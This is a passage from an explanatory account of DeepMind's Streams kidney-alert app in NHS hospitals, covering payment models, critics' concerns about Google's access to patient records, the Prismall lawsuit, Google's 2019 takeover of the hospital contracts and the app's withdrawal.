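The estimated saving of £2,123 per inpatient stay was more favourable to DeepMind, although it left out the company's charge. Connell and colleagues said that length of stay and time in surgery contributed most to the saving, although no single component of cost changed significantly. In a separate analysis, they found that length of stay had increased at both hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

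DeepMind would have earned nothing from these results under a contract that paid for better kidney recovery, but a lot under one that paid for fewer missed emergency cases. A contract based on savings could also have paid well, though the hospital would have had to subtract DeepMind's fee to know whether it had saved money.

Such a contract could easily reward the wrong thing, as the cardiac arrest rates show. The rate fell sharply at the Royal Free, with an odds ratio of 0.55, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited Streams. But the rate also fell at Barnet, where staff were running their own programmes to improve the care of deteriorating patients, and the difference between the hospitals was not significant.

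Even if care improved, it would have been hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to DeepMind's app. The Royal Free's own specialists reviewed and treated the patients, and the studies could not separate the app's effect from theirs, so a trust might have paid DeepMind for work done by the trust's own staff.

The right measure would also have differed between hospitals. Even before Streams, about 15 per cent of the Royal Free's patients with acute kidney injury died within 30 days, compared with 18.1 per cent nationally. A hospital with worse results might have had more to gain, and so more to pay, but the panel noted that an average district hospital was very unlikely to have a dedicated team to answer the alerts. Yeovil planned to use Streams without the alerts, so a payment based on kidney care would have made little sense there.

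## Google's wider interests and its takeover of Streams

Critics argued from 2017 that the data and experience DeepMind was acquiring in the NHS could be worth more to its parent company than any fee hospitals might pay for Streams. DeepMind clearly hoped to build products for a much larger market, but no evidence has emerged that it used the Royal Free's records for anything except Streams. Google took over the hospital contracts in 2019, kept their terms private and announced in 2021 that it would withdraw the app.

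### The case that Google wanted more than fees

Powles and Hodson argued in March 2017 that Google understood the value of a hospital's records and the NHS did not. Records that cover a whole population over several years are especially useful for machine learning. To predict which patients will deteriorate, for example, software has to learn from both people who stayed well and people who fell ill. The 2015 agreement gave DeepMind records of this kind, but did not specify what either side would give the other in return.

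Powles and Hodson also worried about DeepMind's head start. Other companies could ask the NHS for the same data, but they would have to repeat DeepMind's work at their own expense, and fewer would try as its lead grew. Powles and Hodson compared this with a network of gas pipes, which a rival could duplicate but only very inefficiently. They had heard anecdotal reports that start-ups were already avoiding areas where DeepMind was active. They warned that without scrutiny, Google and DeepMind could quickly gain a monopoly over health analytics in Britain and abroad.

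They wrote that Google's interests in NHS data "remain ambiguous". They did not doubt the sincerity of DeepMind's promise to keep the records apart from Google's services, but found little or no legal basis for it in DeepMind's dealings with the Royal Free. They also quoted speeches in which Mustafa Suleyman described aims much broader than kidney alerts. In September 2016 he called DeepMind Health "our first business that's facing outwards" and said it would help to digitise, organise and run the NHS.

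Powles and Hodson wanted the NHS to settle what it would receive before it handed over any data. It could ask for a stake in the resulting products, or a binding promise that every NHS hospital would get them free or at a discount. In 2018 DeepMind Health said discounts and revenue sharing were possible, but did not commit to either.

### The reply from DeepMind and the Royal Free

In a joint response reported by the University of Cambridge, where Powles was a researcher, DeepMind and the Royal Free said the study contained several errors and misrepresented how the NHS used technology to process data. Their spokesman said every trust in the country had IT systems that showed clinicians current and past patient information, under the same laws and regulations. Powles and Hodson answered that the accusations of error were unsubstantiated. They thought DeepMind's access had probably never put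 the security of the data at risk. Powles noted that Google had no stated plans to use the records for advertising, but she was concerned that nothing ruled this out in future.

The reply was reasonable but incomplete. Hospitals do rely on outside companies to store and display records, and this does not give those companies a right to exploit the records. But DeepMind's original 2015 agreement was broader than an ordinary records supplier would usually have had. It covered tools for many other conditions and allowed Google UK to anonymise the records and use them for research, if it followed formal research ethics procedures. The reply, as the University of Cambridge reported it, also did not address the argument about DeepMind's head start.

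A stricter contract was in force by the time Powles and Hodson's study appeared. Royal Free London (2016) said when it announced the new partnership in November 2016 that the data could "never be combined with any Google services or accounts". The study covered only the period up to October 2016, so Powles and Hodson's complaint about weak legal protection applied to the earlier agreement.

### What Google could have gained

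Google could have benefited by using the patient records, learning how to build products for other customers, or selling cloud storage to hospitals. The evidence is strongest for the second of these.

The most detailed account of how DeepMind used patient records comes from a failed class action. In 2022 Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He alleged, among other things, that the companies had used the records to develop or prove their general capabilities and so improve their commercial prospects.

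The companies replied that they had used the records only for Streams. In October 2015 they had applied for ethical approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration. They received it two weeks later but said they never pursued the project. Their main witness was Cían Hughes, a doctor who had played a central part in developing Streams and still worked for Google.

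In *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), Mrs Justice Williams threw out the claim before trial. Under the rules for this kind of action, every member of the group needed a viable claim, including someone who had visited a hospital once and left almost no information. She therefore did not decide whether the companies had wronged patients with fuller records.

On the commercial allegation, Williams found that Prismall had not identified any further use of the records, or anything that undermined the companies' evidence. She held that seeking a commercial advantage was not a separate misuse of the data, but that a company's purposes in receiving private information help determine whether patients can reasonably expect privacy. For her decision, she assumed that DeepMind and Google had planned a wider collaboration with the Royal Free that would be "financially beneficial" to them.

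The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Court of Appeal upholds strike out of representative action* (2025), the judges thought group claims of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring", because the expectation of privacy depends on each person's circumstances. No trial tested Hughes's evidence, and it remained unclear when the companies had dropped their wider plans.

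DeepMind stated its interest in future products in the memorandum of January 2016, where it said it wanted to make the Royal Free an "Anchor Partner", meaning a key site for developing future projects. It also hoped that its technology would benefit other NHS trusts.

By 2019 DeepMind had research results that could be useful far beyond those hospitals. In *DeepMind's health team joins Google Health*, DeepMind reported that the technology from its work with Moorfields could detect eye disease from scans as accurately as experts. With the US Department of Veterans Affairs, it had developed a way to predict patients' deterioration up to 48 hours earlier than was then possible. Dominic King wrote that Google's reach would let the team help millions of patients around the world. His statement fits the review panel's suggestion that DeepMind might use its British experience to earn money abroad,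 though it does not show that Google did so.

Of Google's possible motives, building its cloud business has the least evidence. King listed cloud storage among the kinds of Google expertise his team could now use, but he was describing how it would build products and did not mention selling storage to hospitals. DeepMind had kept the Streams data on servers in secure cages that it rented at another company's data centre. The breast cancer project was to use Google's cloud, but Google was a partner in that project.

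### The pledge about Google and the 2018 announcement

In July 2016 Suleyman pledged that DeepMind would never allow patients' data to be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also said that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. TechCrunch reported that DeepMind would concentrate on research and Google would turn promising results into products for hospitals. The founders wanted Streams to become an AI-powered assistant "for nurses and doctors everywhere". The name DeepMind Health would disappear, but the team would stay in London under King, as part of a Google health unit that David Feinberg was about to lead.

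Critics thought the company was abandoning its pledge. In ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, Powles called the announcement "trust demolition". Phil Booth of medConfidential said DeepMind's owners had handed the health team to Google, "data included". Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College London, saw a competition problem as well as a privacy one.

Booth's charge was premature. King told Digital Health that the contracts had not moved to Google and that DeepMind still stored the data in the same place. The Royal Free said that "nothing will change without our consent". That assurance held, since the contract stayed with DeepMind for another ten months, until the trust agreed to replace it.

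Whether Suleyman's pledge was kept after that replacement depends on how one reads it. No evidence has emerged that Google linked anyone's hospital record to their Google account. But once Google supplied Streams, the app was a Google product that needed patient data to work, and the pledge, taken literally, ruled that out. Only months earlier, the review panel had asked for commitments that would outlast a change like Google's takeover of Streams.

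The review panel ended with the move to Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had been a governance structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity", and was unlikely to suit what was now a global effort. This might explain why Google wanted a panel with a wider remit, but it doesn't explain why the work with British hospitals should have no panel.

In December 2018 James O'Shaughnessy, a health minister, said the government would ask Google why it had dissolved the panel and what it planned to do next. PYMNTS, summarising a 2019 Financial Times report, wrote that the health department would not say whether it had finished this inquiry. Donal O'Donoghue, whom PYMNTS described as the panel's former chair, was disappointed that the experiment "did not have the time to run its course".

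### The contracts of September 2019

Google needed new agreements with the six trusts that had worked with DeepMind, and five signed.

| NHS trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams | Signed with Google |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams | Signed with Google |
| Taunton and Somerset | Streams | Signed with Google, but chose not to use Streams |
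| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams | Declined |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Signed with Google |
| University College London Hospitals | Research on radiotherapy | Signed with Google |

Yeovil said Streams was "not necessary for our organisation at the current time", according to ITPro. King still named Taunton and Somerset among the partners his team would keep working with on the app, but only two of the four trusts that had agreed to take Streams signed up with Google as users. Yeovil and Taunton could turn the app down fairly easily, probably because neither relied on it.

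The price of the new contracts is unknown. Unlike DeepMind, Google said it would not publish its contracts, according to PYMNTS. Royal Free London announced only that it had replaced its agreements "after careful consideration". It did not say whether it would still pay almost nothing or whether the contract would still end in 2021. Google needed the trusts' consent, so the trusts had a chance to fix a later price before agreeing. Neither the trusts nor Google said whether this had happened.

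### How Streams ended

Digital Health's *Google Health's Streams app to go live at Barnet Hospital* (2020) reported that the Royal Free planned to expand the service in January 2020, when up to 60 doctors and nurses at its Barnet hospital would start receiving kidney alerts. But according to Williams, the trust had stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November 2019. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The expansion plan may have fallen through, but Williams also took much of her chronology from the companies' evidence and did not try to settle every disputed fact. If her date is right, by January 2020 the trust was using the app mainly to look up patients' information.

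Google confirmed in August 2021 that it would withdraw Streams. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all the trusts had already stopped using it, although the Royal Free would continue "for the near future". Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) linked the decision to the break-up of Google's health division, which had struggled to agree on a plan and had let major deals come to nothing. Feinberg was leaving to run the records company Cerner.

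However, Google told Olsen that it had decided to close Streams before the reorganisation. JURIST's *Google faces UK lawsuit for NHS patient data breach* (2022) attributed the closure to a lack of interest from health services, an explanation that fits better with the loss of customers. Google chose to concentrate on one clinical product, Care Studio, which helped clinicians search health records and which it was testing in American hospitals. Streams did not lead to the monopoly that Powles and Hodson had feared, because it failed to keep even its first few customers.

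The Royal Free had stopped using the app altogether by 31 January 2023. Hughes estimated that it had produced 52,000 kidney alerts. Williams did not record what the trust used instead.

The judge recorded two large deletions of patient data. In 2016–17 the trust told DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014. In November 2019, two months after signing with Google, the trust ordered a further deletion that left only data from 1 January 2018 onwards. This counts against the idea that Google took over the contract to keep a long archive of patient records. The judge did not say what happened to the remaining data when the trust gave up the app. *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, a retrospective by the Information Commissioner's Office, does not say either. It draws lessons about consent and openness and does not discuss money.

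The Royal Free's original five-year contract would have ended in November 2021, three months after Google confirmed the closure. The trust may have used Streams for up to 14 months after that, on terms that neither side published. It could have paid more in that period, but neither side had much reason to agree to an increase for a product Google was closing. There is no evidence that any hospital paid the market rate Suleyman predicted.
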